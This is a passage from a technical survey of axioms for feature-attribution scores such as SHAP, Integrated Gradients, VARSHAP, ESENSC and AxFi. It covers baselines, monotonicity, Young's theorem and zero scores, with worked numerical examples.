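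The proof shows that a model can have any local behaviour together with any score. For a model with one feature, currently at 0 and with a baseline of 3, completeness makes the score f(0) − f(3). One model rises from −1 to 1 as the feature goes from −1 to 1, then falls back to 0 at 3. Another falls from 1 to −1 over the same range, then rises back to 0 at 3. Both have a score of zero, despite their opposite behaviour near 0. If the first model instead fell to −5 at 3, its score would be 5, but its behaviour near 0 would be the same. With more features, linearity allows the same construction, using a model that depends on only one of them.

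A worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study averages. They consider the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. For example, if a = 1, n = 2, and the baseline cases have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the score is −0.6, even though raising x would raise the output.

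They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tables. On the images, all the methods were close to chance.

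Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question, then running the model on altered inputs. They estimate that with about 20,000 runs, a test of whether ten pixels of a possible watermark affect a sufficiently smooth model would detect a real effect over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

The theorem undermines the use of the scores to advise a loan applicant, unless the adviser knows more about the model. It doesn't show that the scores are wrong about what they measure. In the one-feature example, the score of zero is correct, because the output at 0 equals the output at the baseline.

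*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers methods that are complete for a fixed baseline, satisfy additivity and give zero to features the model ignores. If small changes to the model can't change the scores much, each score is close to the model's slope for that feature times the feature's distance from the baseline. The error shrinks as the model gets closer to linear, so for a nearly linear model the scores predict the effect of changing a feature.

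Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms are too restrictive, and they keep only additivity. They assign scores to models that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build other models from these. In their two-feature example, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature is fixed and the other varies evenly from 0 to 1. But this can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. For example, if the model just outputs the first feature, the second always scores 1/2.

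Changing the axioms may not help much if the problem is explaining one prediction at a time. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that the user still considers possible. Complexity here is how well the models in the set can fit random labels. SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, but informative if she also knows that the tree is shallow. The gradient, which doesn't satisfy the completeness axiom, is also uninformative for differentiable models in general, but becomes informative when their slopes and curvature are small. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such facts about a model, or give explanations that hold for a whole region around the input.

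Correlated features create a separate obstacle. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, using the proof checker Lean, that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. Suppose one model uses feature A and ignores its duplicate B, while an equally accurate model does the opposite. A faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same for both has to leave the pair unranked. The proof uses neither additivity nor efficiency, so dropping those axioms wouldn't avoid the conflict.

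## The empty-set value: what the model is worth with no features

Additivity and efficiency have critics, but few game theorists object to the convention that v(∅) = 0. A coalition with no members does no work and earns nothing, and there would be no one to receive any earnings.

Requiring v(∅) = 0 also keeps Shapley's axioms consistent. Suppose a value function equals 5 for every subset, including the empty one. No feature ever changes the value, so the null-player axiom gives every feature a score of zero. But if efficiency requires the scores to sum to v(N), they must sum to 5.

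A predictive model seldom satisfies v(∅) = 0, because v(∅) is its output at the baseline or its average output. Merrick and Taly explain a prediction of 210 bike rentals in a certain hour. With the rest of the data as the reference, their feature scores sum to about 60, so v(∅) is about 150 rentals. Yeh and colleagues' null axiom ties v(∅) to the baseline but does not require v(∅) to be zero.

### Two repairs that give the same scores

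One repair is to subtract the empty-set value from the value of every subset, giving w(S) = v(S) − v(∅), which is zero for the empty set. The other, used by SHAP, is to leave v unchanged and keep v(∅) as a separate term, φ₀, which *mSHAP* (2021) describes as the model's bias.

Both repairs give the same Shapley scores. For any feature i and any subset S that lacks it,

w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) = [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(∅)] − [v(S) − v(∅)] = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

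Subtracting v(∅) from the value of every feature set doesn't change any marginal contribution, because the constant cancels, so the Shapley values stay the same. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can therefore assume v(∅) = 0 "without loss of generality".

Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, extends the argument to every method that satisfies consistency. If two models have the same value function after subtraction, a feature's marginal contributions are equal in both. Since the contributions in each model are at least as large as those in the other, consistency requires the same of the feature's scores, so the scores must be equal.

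Ablation and MCI also use only marginal contributions, so the constant doesn't affect them, but it does shift the bivariate score, v({i}). In the example with features A, B and C, suppose an analyst uses raw accuracy as the value function and forgets to subtract the 50% that guessing achieves. The Shapley scores are still 7, 7 and 4, but the bivariate scores become 62, 62 and 50, so C gets 50 points although it is useless alone.

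### Subtraction does not choose the baseline

For example, the model f = x₁ × x₂ multiplies two features and outputs 6 at the input (2, 3). To explain this output, the table gives the baseline value function and the Shapley scores for three baselines.

| Baseline | v(∅) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
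| (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

With the baseline (1, 1), x₁ contributes 2 − 1 = 1 if it comes first and 6 − 3 = 3 if it comes second, so its score is 2. For x₂ the contributions are 2 and 4, so its score is 3. Subtracting v(∅) = 1 from all four values gives 0, 1, 2 and 5 and leaves both scores unchanged. However, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) breaks the tie between the two features and gives x₂ the higher score.

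The baselines (0, 0) and (0, 2) both have an empty-set value of zero, so neither needs repair, but their scores differ greatly. A reader who knows only the scores and φ₀ therefore can't tell which comparison the analyst made. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with the same model at the input (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2, while (1, 0) gives all the credit to x₂. They regard both results as valid because the two baselines correspond to different questions.

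### Fixed baselines, data averages and neutral inputs

A fixed baseline takes little compute, since each subset needs only one run of the model, and it gives the input one specific reference to be compared with. Zero is a common default, but some quantities can't be zero. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which estimates Shapley values for neural networks that predict physical quantities across space, gives permeability and density as examples and recommends a mean baseline for them. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also uses a mean state as the reference when it applies SHAP to the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection. A mean can also describe something impossible, such as the average applicant to the moving company, who is 90% male.

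Some researchers look for a neutral input that carries no information, such as an all-black image or an empty string. If such an input exists, φ₀ is the model's output with no evidence, and the scores show what the evidence adds. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral input.

Even a natural blank input can give misleading scores when used as the baseline. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always scores zero, because replacing one value with the other changes nothing. With an all-black baseline, for example, the black feathers in a photograph of a penguin get no credit. Requiring the baseline to have a neutral output isn't enough either. The product x₁ × x₂ is zero whenever either feature is zero, so many baselines qualify, and the table shows how much the scores can differ between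 two of them.

Averaging over the data avoids singling out one input and suits someone who wants to compare a prediction with the usual one. Merrick and Taly use additivity to prove that the marginal scores are the averages of the scores obtained by taking each case as a baseline. For example, if half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), the scores in the multiplication example are 2.5 and 3, and φ₀ is 0.5. Using the average case, (0.5, 0.5), as a fixed baseline instead gives scores of about 2.6 and 3.1 and a φ₀ of 0.25.

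The average can hide large scores of opposite sign. In the bike-rental example, the hour of the day gets an average score of only 3 because its positive and negative scores nearly cancel, yet it has the largest absolute score in over 60% of the comparisons with single cases.

The cases in the average also need to be realistic. Merrick and Taly explain why a model gives one adult a low probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. When they draw reference values evenly from the whole possible range, φ₀ is 0.82 and the person's lack of capital gains scores −0.79. Almost every artificial reference person has capital gains, while over 90% of real people in the dataset have none. With the real data as the reference, φ₀ is 0.24 and the lack of capital gains scores −0.03.

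Merrick and Taly conclude that the person asking for an explanation should choose the reference cases. They cite psychologists who argue that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. For example, a student who gets a B+ wants to know what separates her essay from those that got an A−, not from all the essays. The table shows the same idea for a rejected loan application with a predicted default risk of 0.28.

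| Reference | φ₀ | Recently opened accounts | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

This applicant's credit score, income and debts seem irrelevant when she is compared with all applicants, many of whom the bank also rejected, but they count against her when she is compared with the people who got loans. The second comparison is more useful to her, which is a good argument for choosing the reference group to suit the question. But this flexibility also lets a bank choose whichever group makes its decision look best, so *OperatorSHAP* sensibly recommends reporting the baseline with the scores.

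Experiments haven't settled the choice. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed explanations based on eight value functions to 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews in total. The zero baseline did best on a standard test that removes the top-ranked features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. But the odds that a reviewer called its explanations clear were 0.57 times the average. Compared with no explanation, the mean baseline raised the odds of higher reviewer confidence by about half. None of the eight made reviewers' decisions reliably more accurate, so the extra confidence is worrying.

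### What zero means for a global score

Global value functions usually meet the condition by construction. When v(S) is the reduction in loss that the features in S make possible, the empty set has a value of zero because it gives no reduction. Zero then represents the performance of the best guess without features, which may already be very good. If 99% of card payments are legitimate, always guessing "legitimate" is 99% accurate. If v measures gains in accuracy instead, all the features together can be worth at most one percentage point, however well they identify fraud.

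For a fixed model, a value of zero can also represent a poor guess. Sarpong and Commey write SAGE's value function as a constant minus the model's expected loss. Setting the constant to the expected loss with no features makes v(∅) zero.

Suppose the outcome has a mean of 10 and a variance of 25, but the model's predictions average 12. If we use the model's average prediction when no features are known, the mean squared error is 25 + 2² = 29. Always predicting 10, the best constant guess, would give an error of 25. If the error with all the features is 9, the scores sum to 20 when measured from the model's average prediction and 16 when measured from the best constant guess. The features get the extra 4 points for correcting a bias that the model introduced. An analyst who wants to know how much the features reveal about the outcome should therefore measure from the best constant guess.

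### VARSHAP: variance instead of output

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) object to any reference that depends on the whole dataset. They simulated three groups of patients whose outcome was X₁ + 0.2X₂, then changed the formula for one group to X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂. The model behaved as before for a patient at the centre of another group, but that patient's SHAP score for X₂ changed from positive to negative because the altered group was part of the reference data.

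Their alternative keeps the Shapley formula but changes what v measures. They add random noise to the features outside S, centred on the patient's own values, and let v(S) be the variance of the model's output. With all features fixed, the output can't vary, so v(N) is zero and the scores sum to −v(∅). The empty set typically has the largest variance. A large negative score means knowing the feature removes much of the uncertainty.

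For x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), suppose each feature has independent noise with variance 1. The variance of the output is 14 with neither feature fixed, 4 with x₁ fixed, 9 with x₂ fixed and 0 with both fixed. The scores are −9.5 for x₁ and −4.5 for x₂. This ranks x₁ first, while the baseline (1, 1) ranked x₂ first. Near (2, 3), raising x₁ by one unit adds 3 to the output, and raising x₂ by the same amount adds 2.

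Gajewski and colleagues justify variance partly by shift invariance, the requirement that adding a constant to every model output should not change the features' relative importance. This is a weak reason to abandon SHAP, because its scores already have this property. The constant goes into φ₀ and cancels from every marginal contribution. Variance follows only from the stronger requirement that the value function meas, around the local mean, how far outputs spread, treat rises and falls alike, and add up over independent sources of variation.

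Because these scores treat rises and falls alike, they lose the sign of an effect, as Létoffé and colleagues' corrected scores do. In a linear model, features with coefficients of 3 and −3 get the same score if their noise has the same variance. The analyst must also still choose the amount of noise, which determines how large a neighbourhood the scores describe.

Gajewski and colleagues ranked eight versions of VARSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on several measures across three datasets. The best versions of VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39, compared with 3.74 for KernelSHAP with reference cases from the data and 4.86 for KernelSHAP with a zero baseline. The order of the two KernelSHAP versions depended on the test. On one measure of faithfulness to the model, their average ranks were 2.13 with data and 5.63 with zeros. On a variant labelled "black", which presumably blanks out features with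 zeros, they were 6.63 and 3.75. A test that removes features also requires a reference, and the choice of reference can affect which method ranks best.

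## Monotonicity: three requirements under one name

Researchers who require v(∅) = 0 often require v to be monotone as well. Harel and colleagues require every global value function to satisfy both. But "monotonicity" has at least three meanings in this literature, and none of the three requirements implies another.

| Requirement | What changes | What must not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone value function | A feature joins a subset | The subset's value |
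| Strong monotonicity | The value function, so that all of a feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same | That feature's score |
| Demand monotonicity | The input's value for a feature rises, in a model whose output never falls when that feature rises | That feature's score |

Monotonicity of the value function constrains v alone, strong monotonicity constrains the importance function, and demand monotonicity constrains the whole procedure, from the model to the scores.

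### Value functions that never fall

A value function v is monotone if v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever T contains all of S. This suits measures of information, because someone who learns an extra fact can always ignore it. If v is monotone, no marginal contribution is negative, so the bivariate, ablation, Shapley and MCI scores are all at least zero.

The condition can fail for a single case, as with the person who carries a lighter but doesn't smoke. Suppose 20% of people carry a lighter, and 30% of them get cancer, compared with 5% of everyone else. The overall rate is 10%. If value is the fall in squared error, the average value of knowing who carries a lighter is 0.01. But for a carrier who never gets cancer, the correct prediction is 0, and the predicted risk rises from 10% to 30%. The squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.09, so the local value of "lighter" is −0.08. This is why Harel and colleagues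 don't require local value functions to be monotone.

The condition can also fail for models that overfit, meaning that they learn chance patterns in their training data. Suppose 70% of customers renew a subscription, and the only feature is a random number. Without it, a model that always predicts "renews" is right 70% of the time. With the feature, a nearest-neighbour model copies the outcome of the most similar customer in its training data, who is effectively a random customer. It is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so adding the feature lowers v by 12 percentage points.

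Whether that is a problem depends on the question. A scientist who wants to know how much can be learned from the random number should treat the −12 as an estimation error, since the true amount is zero. An engineer choosing features for this particular model would want to see the −12.

### Strong monotonicity

A monotone value function can still get strange scores, because the condition doesn't restrict the importance function. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, started from Nimrod Megiddo's modest requirement that no player's score should fall if the value of the full set rises and all other values stay the same. Megiddo had shown that the nucleolus, another way to divide a payoff, violates even this.

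Young's stronger version compares one feature i in two value functions, v and w:

if v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) for every subset S, then φ_i(v) ≥ φ_i(w).

For example, if a bank retrains its loan model and income now adds more to the prediction in every combination with other features, the score for income shouldn't fall. The axiom doesn't apply if income adds less in even one combination, so it covers few real changes.

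If a feature has the same marginal contributions in v and w, the axiom applies in both directions, so the feature's two scores must be equal. This weaker condition, called marginality, means that a feature's score depends only on its own marginal contributions. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that Young's theorem still holds when marginality replaces the full axiom.

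Only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Young published this theorem in a journal in 1985, and his 1982 proof covers superadditive games. The proof below uses the same kind of induction for every value function with v(∅) = 0, with symmetry in the form of equal treatment. The induction is on the number of non-zero coefficients c_T when v is written as a sum of terms c_T·u_T, where each u_T is a unanimity game. Let φ be any importance function that satisfies the three axioms.

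1. If there are no terms, v is zero everywhere. All features are interchangeable and their scores sum to zero, so every score is zero.
2. Now suppose φ equals the Shapley value for every game with at most k terms, and let v have k + 1. Let R be the set of features that belong to T in every term.
3. Take a feature i outside R and delete every term whose set T lacks i. Feature i adds nothing to those terms, so its marginal contributions don't change, and by marginality neither does its score. At most k terms remain, so the score of i is its Shapley value in the smaller game. This is also its Shapley value in v, because the Shapley value depends only on marginal contributions.
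4. The features inside R are interchangeable, because no term has any effect until all of them are present. They must therefore share equally whatever is left of v(N) after step 3. The Shapley value also satisfies efficiency and equal treatment, so it gives them the same scores.

To find the score of A in the three-feature example, keep only the terms that involve A:

12·u_A − 12·u_AB + 6·u_AC − 6·u_ABC.

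In this smaller game, A is worth 12, AB 0, AC 18 and ABC 0, which is what A adds in each case. To find B's score, we delete the terms without B, leaving −12·u_AB − 6·u_ABC. C gets −2 in that game, and A and B split the remaining −16, so B scores −8. The same procedure gives C a score of 1. The full set is worth 0, so A scores 0 + 8 − 1 = 7.

### What strong monotonicity replaces

Young's axioms do not include additivity or the null-player axiom, but they imply both. A null player has the same marginal contributions as in a game that is zero everywhere, so it scores zero. Additivity follows because the only rule that satisfies Young's axioms is the Shapley value, which is additive.

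In the other direction, marginality follows from the two axioms it replaces, additivity and the null-player axiom. If a feature has the same marginal contributions in v and w, it is a null player in v − w and scores zero there, so additivity gives it the same score in v and w. Young thought marginality "only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself".

Marginality also gives a better reason to reject the rule that splits v(N) equally among the features that aren't null players. Of Shapley's axioms, only additivity excludes this rule. The rule gives A a score of 6 in the original example but zero in the smaller game above, because the full set there is worth zero. A makes the same contributions in both games, so its score changes only because of what B and C contribute without it.

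The objection that importance is relative is a weak reason to give up marginality. A gene that adds 5 points seems to matter more if the other genes add 5 than if they add 60, but an analyst can get a relative score by dividing each Shapley value by the total.

A stronger objection is to efficiency. MCI and the bivariate, ablation and Banzhaf scores all satisfy strong monotonicity and equal treatment when v(∅) = 0, so only efficiency excludes them. Young's theorem therefore gives no new argument against someone who, like Catav and colleagues, doesn't want scores that divide up a total.

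### A proof that stays within monotone games

The induction proof has a gap if the scoring rule is defined only for monotone value functions. The smaller game above is not monotone, because its value falls from 18 for AC to 0 for ABC, so the rule gives it no scores.

Pintér closes the gap with a different proof, which takes only one step in the three-feature example. C adds 0 to the empty set and 6 to every other subset. C makes the same contributions in a game where any one feature is worth 0, any two are worth 6 and all three are worth 12. That game is monotone and its features are interchangeable, so each scores 4. By marginality, C also scores 4 in the original game. A and B are interchangeable there, so each gets 7 of the remaining 14.

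With more features, Pintér repeats this step, making one more feature interchangeable each time. He proves that if the original game is monotone, the intermediate games can always be chosen to be monotone too. The proof also works for strictly monotone games, where Shapley's own axioms do not determine a unique score. Young's axioms are therefore the better choice for an analyst who considers only games where every feature helps.

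### Raising a feature's value

Demand monotonicity comes from economic research on cost sharing, where it requires that a customer who asks for more of a good shouldn't pay less. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to models. If a model's output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature in the input, with everything else fixed, shouldn't lower the feature's score.

Shapley values with a fixed baseline have this property, and Chen (2023) gives a short proof in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*. When feature i rises, v(S) stays the same for any S without i, because it takes i's value from the baseline. The value v(S ∪ {i}) rises or stays the same, because the model is non-decreasing in i. So none of i's marginal contributions falls, and neither does their average. The same argument works for any importance function that satisfies strong monotonicity. Marginal expectations also have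 the property, because their scores are averages over many baselines.

Conditional expectations pass if the features are independent but can fail otherwise. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model f = 100x + y. We can read f as the price premium of a house in thousands of dollars, with 100 for a sea view and 1 for a garage. A third of the houses have both, a third only the view, and a third only the garage.

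| House | v(none) | v(view) | v(garage) | v(both) | Score of "garage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View, no garage | 67.3 | 100.5 | 100 | 100 | 16.1 |
| View and garage | 67.3 | 100.5 | 51 | 101 | −7.9 |

Here v(garage) is the expected premium when we know only whether the house has a garage. Adding a garage raises the premium by 1 but lowers the garage score by 24. This happens because every house without a garage has a sea view, so learning that a house has no garage greatly raises its expected premium. The lower score doesn't violate strong monotonicity, because the garage's two marginal contributions move in opposite directions. From the first row to the second, its contribution to the empty set falls from 32.7 to −16.3, while its contribution to the view rises from −0.5 to 0.5. But an owner who used these scores to decide whether to build a garage would get the wrong answer.

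Sundararajan and Najmi found no significant failures of this kind in models trained on data from 442 diabetes patients, so the problem may be rare when features are less closely related.

They also state a version of strong monotonicity for models. If two models never decrease in a feature, and one is at least as steep in that feature everywhere, the feature's score in that model should be at least as large in magnitude. Scores based on conditional expectations can fail this requirement even when the features are independent. Suppose a feature x is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the case to be explained has x = 2. In a model that adds x to the output, the score is the value of x minus its average, 2 − 2 = 0. In a flatter model that adds √x, the score is larger, 1.414 − 1.382 = 0.032.

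Marginal expectations give the same result because the features are independent. This seems reasonable for scores that compare a case with the average. If a case has exactly the average x, there is nothing to explain in the first model, however steep the model is.

### Integrated Gradients and late payments

Integrated Gradients can violate demand monotonicity, because raising a feature also moves the line along which the method adds up the model's slope. Chen's example is the function x₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂). With a baseline of zero and x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 1 to 3 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.75. The baseline Shapley score of x₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.375, but its Integrated Gradients score falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The line to the new input runs through points where x₁ is three times x₂ and the output depends mostly on x₂.

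This difference is enough to separate the two methods. Sundararajan and Najmi start with linearity, zero scores for features the model ignores, a symmetry axiom and the requirement that scores don't depend on units of measurement. Adding demand monotonicity leaves only baseline Shapley values, apart from minor technical conditions, while adding proportionality instead leaves only Integrated Gradients. Proportionality requires scores to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

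Chen doubts that demand monotonicity is always necessary and argues that comparisons between features can matter more. For example, a lender should always treat a payment more than two months late as worse than one that is less late. Suppose a model adds 20 percentage points to the predicted risk of default for each payment more than two months late and 10 for each payment one to two months late, up to a limit of 30. An applicant has six payments more than two months late and one that is one to two months late.

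| Method | Six longer delays | One shorter delay | Per longer delay | Per shorter delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 25 | 5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 27.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Baseline Shapley gives each shorter delay a worse score than each longer one, although the model never ranks them that way. Chen therefore recommends Integrated Gradients when such comparisons matter and baseline Shapley values when demand monotonicity matters.

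When an applicant asks why her risk has gone up since last year, Chen suggests using last year's record as the baseline. If the model is non-decreasing in a feature that rose, Integrated Gradients then never gives that feature a negative score. This answers her question, but it doesn't help someone comparing two applicants against the same baseline, because an extra late payment could still lower the score for late payments.

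### ESENSC and the cost of computing scores

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, look for a score that takes less computation than the Shapley value. They use differential marginality, a relative of marginality that compares two features. Suppose v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) is the same in two games for every subset S that lacks both i and j. Then the difference between the scores of i and j must also be the same in both games. The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies differential marginality, efficiency and the null-player axiom.

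ESENSC satisfies only a restricted form of differential marginality. It works as follows.

1. Give each feature the average of its bivariate score, measured from v(∅), and its ablation score.
2. Call a feature active if at least one of those two scores is non-zero.
3. Divide whatever is left of v(N) − v(∅) equally among the active features, and give the others zero.

In the three-feature example, step 1 gives 6, 6 and 3. These add up to 15, so each feature gets another point. The final scores are 7, 7 and 4, the same as the Shapley values. With three active features, the two rules always agree.

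Restricted differential marginality applies only when both games have the same active features, including i and j. Hiraki and colleagues add two more axioms: if features interact only in pairs, each pair must split its joint effect equally, and the scores may depend on the values of at most 2n + 2 subsets. They prove that with four or more features, only ESENSC satisfies these axioms together with efficiency and the null-player axiom. The Shapley value satisfies all of them except the limit on subsets, so the argument for ESENSC is that it requires less computation, not that it is fairer.

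For 16 features, an exact Shapley value requires 65,536 values of v, while ESENSC requires only 34. But ESENSC can give a feature a negative score even if v is monotone. In an example with four features, the full set and the set {2, 3, 4} are each worth 1. Every other subset containing feature 1 is worth 0.1, and all remaining subsets are worth 0. Step 1 gives 0.05 to feature 1 and 0.45 to each of the others, a total of 1.4. Subtracting the extra 0.4 equally lowers each score by 0.1, so feature 1 ends up with −0.05.

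Feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.075. Adding it never lowers a subset's value, so its contributions are at least as large as those of a null player, which scores zero. The negative score therefore violates strong monotonicity.

ESENSC can also miss important features, because it uses only the smallest and largest subsets. Suppose an outcome depends on whether two coin flips differ, and the data contain the first flip, a copy of it, and the second flip. Neither copy improves accuracy alone, and removing one from the full set doesn't reduce it, so both copies score 0 and the second flip gets all 50 points of accuracy. The Shapley value gives 8.3 to each copy and 33.3 to the second flip.

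Hiraki and colleagues compared ESENSC with exact SHAP on neural networks and boosted trees trained on California house prices, using up to 16 features. They report that ESENSC's scores and rankings were close to those of exact SHAP, and closer than those of many common approximations, including KernelSHAP. Results were similar on a second dataset about home-equity loans. With up to 512 features, ESENSC's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of features.

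These tests are encouraging for ordinary tables of data, but they probably favour ESENSC because the house-price data have only eight real features and the rest are random noise. When all features are active, the two scores can differ only if three or more features interact, and noise features add few such interactions. Duplicates that matter only in combination, like the coin flips, would be a harder test.

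### Monotonicity for features that guarantee a prediction

Logic-based scores have their own monotonicity conditions, based on abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) proposes minimal monotonicity. If every abductive explanation that contains a feature in one case is also an abductive explanation in a second case, the feature's score shouldn't be lower in the second case. This resembles Young's axiom, with explanations in place of marginal contributions.

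They combine it with symmetry and a score of zero for features in no explanation. Under these conditions, the Deegan–Packel index is the only score that sums to the number of explanations, and the Holler–Packel index is the only one that sums to their combined size. A different monotonicity condition ranks features by the size of the smallest explanation that contains them. It helps to characterize the responsibility index, which gives each feature a score of 1 divided by that size.

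Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has savings plus either a job or a pension. For an applicant with all four, the explanations are {guarantor}, {savings, job} and {savings, pension}. The table shows the indices before any scaling.

| Score | Guarantor | Savings | Job | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
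| Responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Savings comes first, ties for first or ties for last, depending on the index.

*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) instead compares two features within the same case. If every abductive explanation that contains feature i also contains feature j, j should score at least as high as i. The paper adds a matching condition for contrastive explanations, the minimal sets of features whose change can alter the prediction.

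The applicant would lose the loan if she had neither a guarantor nor savings, or if she had no guarantor, job or pension. The guarantor is in both sets and savings are in only one, so the contrastive condition requires the guarantor to score at least as high as savings. The Holler–Packel index violates this.

Their own score, AxFi, satisfies the contrastive condition. It counts the altered inputs that change the prediction through each contrastive explanation, and v(S) measures how many of these inputs become impossible when the features in S are fixed. The Shapley value of v splits each explanation's count equally among its features. For the applicant, each explanation corresponds to one altered input, so the scores are 5/12 for the guarantor, 1/4 for savings and 1/6 each for the job and pension.

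But AxFi can violate the condition for abductive explanations, and SHAP satisfies neither condition. Suppose a bank requires an identity check and either savings or a job. The identity check is in every abductive explanation, so the condition requires it to score at least as high as savings. If one altered application fails only the identity check, while five fail on both savings and job, AxFi gives the identity check 1/2 and savings 5/4. This ranking would be unhelpful to an auditor who wants to know which requirement no applicant can avoid, though someone who wants to know where an application could go wrong in the most ways might prefer it.

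Huang and colleagues compared AxFi with a scaled Deegan–Packel index on ten datasets, using 50 cases from each. They measured agreement on the top five features, with identical rankings scoring 0.97. Average agreement ranged from 0.08 on a dataset about wine to 0.79 on one about software defects. The two scores also weight explanations differently, so the monotonicity conditions can't explain all the disagreement.

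For classification trees, AxFi took less than a third as long as the Deegan–Packel index. For boosted trees trained to recognize vehicles, both took hundreds of thousands of times as long as SHAP, so they are impractical for large models of that kind.

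## Triviality: when a score should be zero

A score of zero has practical consequences. Analysts may drop the feature from the model, and an auditor may take a zero for "sex" as evidence that a model treats men and women alike. Harel and colleagues link zero scores to the value function through a requirement they call triviality. It has two parts, with labels added for convenience:

- No lost value: if v(S) ≠ 0, at least one feature in S has a non-zero score.
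- No unearned score: if a feature has a non-zero score, adding it changes the value of at least one subset.

"No unearned score" restates the null-player axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes v. The bivariate, ablation, Shapley and MCI scores all satisfy it when v(∅) = 0, because each is a marginal contribution, or an average or maximum of marginal contributions.

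"No lost value" doesn't follow from Shapley's axioms. It also requires v(∅) to be zero, because any set with a non-zero value must contain a feature with a non-zero score, and the empty set contains no features. The bike-rental model predicts about 150 rentals on average, so it can satisfy triviality only after the analyst subtracts that average.

### Which scores lose value

Ablation leaves value unassigned when features duplicate one another. In the three-feature example, A and B are worth 12 points together, but both score zero. The bivariate score does the same when features help only in combination. The two coin flips in the earlier example are worth 50 points together, but each scores zero.

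The Shapley value and MCI never lose value if v is monotone and v(∅) = 0.

1. Suppose v(S) ≠ 0. Since v starts at zero and never falls, v(S) is positive.
2. Add the members of S one at a time, starting from the empty set. Their marginal contributions sum to v(S), so at least one member makes a positive contribution.
3. That feature's other contributions can't be negative, because v is monotone. The Shapley value averages all its contributions with positive weights, so its score is positive. MCI takes the largest contribution, which is also positive.

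Some scores, by design, can add up to less than the full feature set is worth. Raskutti and colleagues describe MinShap, which gives a feature its smallest marginal contribution to any subset. It tests whether the feature adds anything once all the others are known. In the three-feature example, every MinShap score is zero, although the full set is worth 18.

Zero is the correct score for A and B given what MinShap tests, because each is redundant given the other. It is wrong for C, which adds nothing to the empty set but adds 6 points to A and B. MinShap works as a test only if a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set, and C breaks this condition.

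### When positive and negative contributions cancel

The Shapley value can lose value if v is not monotone. Suppose a model predicts how many days sooner a patient will recover. Drug 1 alone speeds recovery by one day, drug 2 alone has no effect, and the two together delay recovery by one day. For a patient who takes both, with no drugs as the baseline:

| Subset | none | drug 1 | drug 2 | both |
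|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Drug 1 contributes 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so it scores zero, even though the set containing only drug 1 has a value of 1. Drug 2 contributes 0 if it comes first and −2 if it comes second, so it scores −1.

A doctor who took that zero to mean that drug 1 is irrelevant would be mistaken, because stopping it would remove the predicted delay. Integrated Gradients has the same problem, since it also gives scores of 0 and −1 if the model is x₁ − 2x₁x₂.

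Harel and colleagues write that triviality and a related property, "no lost value", "stem naturally from the SHAP function". "No lost value" does so only under a restriction such as monotonicity. SHAP's main use is to explain single predictions, for which v often isn't monotone.

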